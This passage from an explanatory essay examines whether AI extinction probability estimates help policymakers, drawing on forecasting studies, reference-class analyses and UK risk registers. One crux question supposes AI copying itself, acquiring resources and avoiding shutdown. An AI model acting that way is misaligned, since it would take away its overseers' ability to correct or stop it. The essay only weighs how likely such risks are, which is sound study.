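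Rough estimates are also useful for following how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. An official who watched the number rise would have had some warning, even without knowing exactly how far to trust it.

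Extinction forecasts will never get this kind of confirmation. Hickman conceded that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than the events that might precede a catastrophe. That view is fairly close to the Singapore proposal to track dangerous abilities, and it makes a single headline figure seem less important than either side sometimes suggests.

Another reply is that governments need to know only that the probability is above some minimum. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. The 1% is the chance of developing the technology, so the chance of extinction could be lower.

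In a discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, one critic objected that AI safety already gets plenty of attention and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. If the critic is right, even a high probability wouldn't justify more spending, because the money would achieve nothing.

How much evidence a government needs depends heavily on what the policy costs. Suppose a £100 million programme to test AI models lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at £12,500 each, which is cheap. The one in a million is invented, and the hard part is knowing whether testing lowers the risk at all. Halting AI development worldwide would cost vastly more, so a government would need much stronger evidence that the danger was real and that a halt would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections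 are therefore strongest against the most drastic proposals.

### Two attempts to make the numbers useful

Specialists have tried using probabilities to understand why they disagree. In April and May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so neither group represented experts in general.

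The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

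Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular test will find dangerous abilities. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the test found them and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. These two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the original 1%. A question is most useful for settling an argument if its answer is likely to bring both sides closer together.

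One of the best questions to come out of the eight weeks of work was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer, which might not come until 2030, was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The numbers were more useful for identifying what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of a wider range of severe harms in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics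 by 2450. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about timing, which would have been hard to discover by debating whether the risk was "serious".

Several sceptics also considered their own low estimates alarming. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. On that view, the groups could have agreed on a policy even though their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

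They would have had more trouble filling in an official risk register. The table converts four estimates into five-year probabilities on the British scale, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

| Whose estimate | Original estimate | Over five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade | More than 5% | 4 or higher |
| Concerned group | 20% by 2100 | 1.4% | 3 |
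| Metaculus users | About 3% by 2100 | 0.2% | On the border of 1 and 2 |
| Sceptical group | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.008% | 1 |

Hubinger's estimate would put AI level with an unknown pandemic or above it, whereas the sceptics' would give it the lowest likelihood rating on the British scale. Assuming a constant yearly risk is crude, since many people expect the danger to rise as AI becomes more capable. The estimates also cover slightly different outcomes. But the scale allows for a good deal of imprecision, and the forecasts are too far apart even for that.

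In a second attempt, also from May 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to supply the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor later said were missing. His *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collected dozens of reference classes for superhuman AI, from asteroid strikes and product recalls to the large animals that died out after humans arrived. His estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted these classes.

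One class shows why the range is so wide. Humanity has survived every dangerous invention so far, so the observed rate of extinction is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is also zero, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical formula that gives the next invention a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless ones. The risk is about 4.5% if you count ten earlier inventions as comparably threatening, but about 0.6% if you count 80, and no historical record can settle which inventions belong on the list.

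Freitas-Groff called the work "a rough, non-academic exercise" and a starting point for people to adjust. He concluded that most of the classes did not support a probability of extinction above 50%, but that the risk was not so tiny that it mattered only because the stakes were enormous. There is little sign that officials used the analysis. Its range does not appear in the international report's section on loss of control or in the British government's pages on AI.

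### Has any official decision depended on a probability?

Probabilities can affect government decisions. According to Compton, a probability helped to clear the first atomic bomb test, and the national security officials in an experiment by Friedman and colleagues became more cautious when given numbers. But the physicists had a theory they could use to calculate the odds of a runaway reaction, and the experiment did not concern AI.

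No comparable case is known for extinction from AI. Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the extinction statement to support their plans without adding a figure. Ministers may have seen estimates in private, and the department's AI risk register could contain some. To show that a number changed a decision, one would need a record that officials chose an option at an estimated risk of 5% and would have rejected it at 0.5%.

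Even for pandemics, which do have a score, it is hard to tell how much the number matters. The UK government prioritises planning for a new pandemic, but it might well have done so after Covid-19 without calculating anything. It also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, so much of its planning would stay the same if some of the probabilities were wrong.

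Officials who have a number may not know how to interpret it. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and described this as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the figure would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as optimistic. They complained that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They preferred the extinction statement, which they called "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagreed with it.
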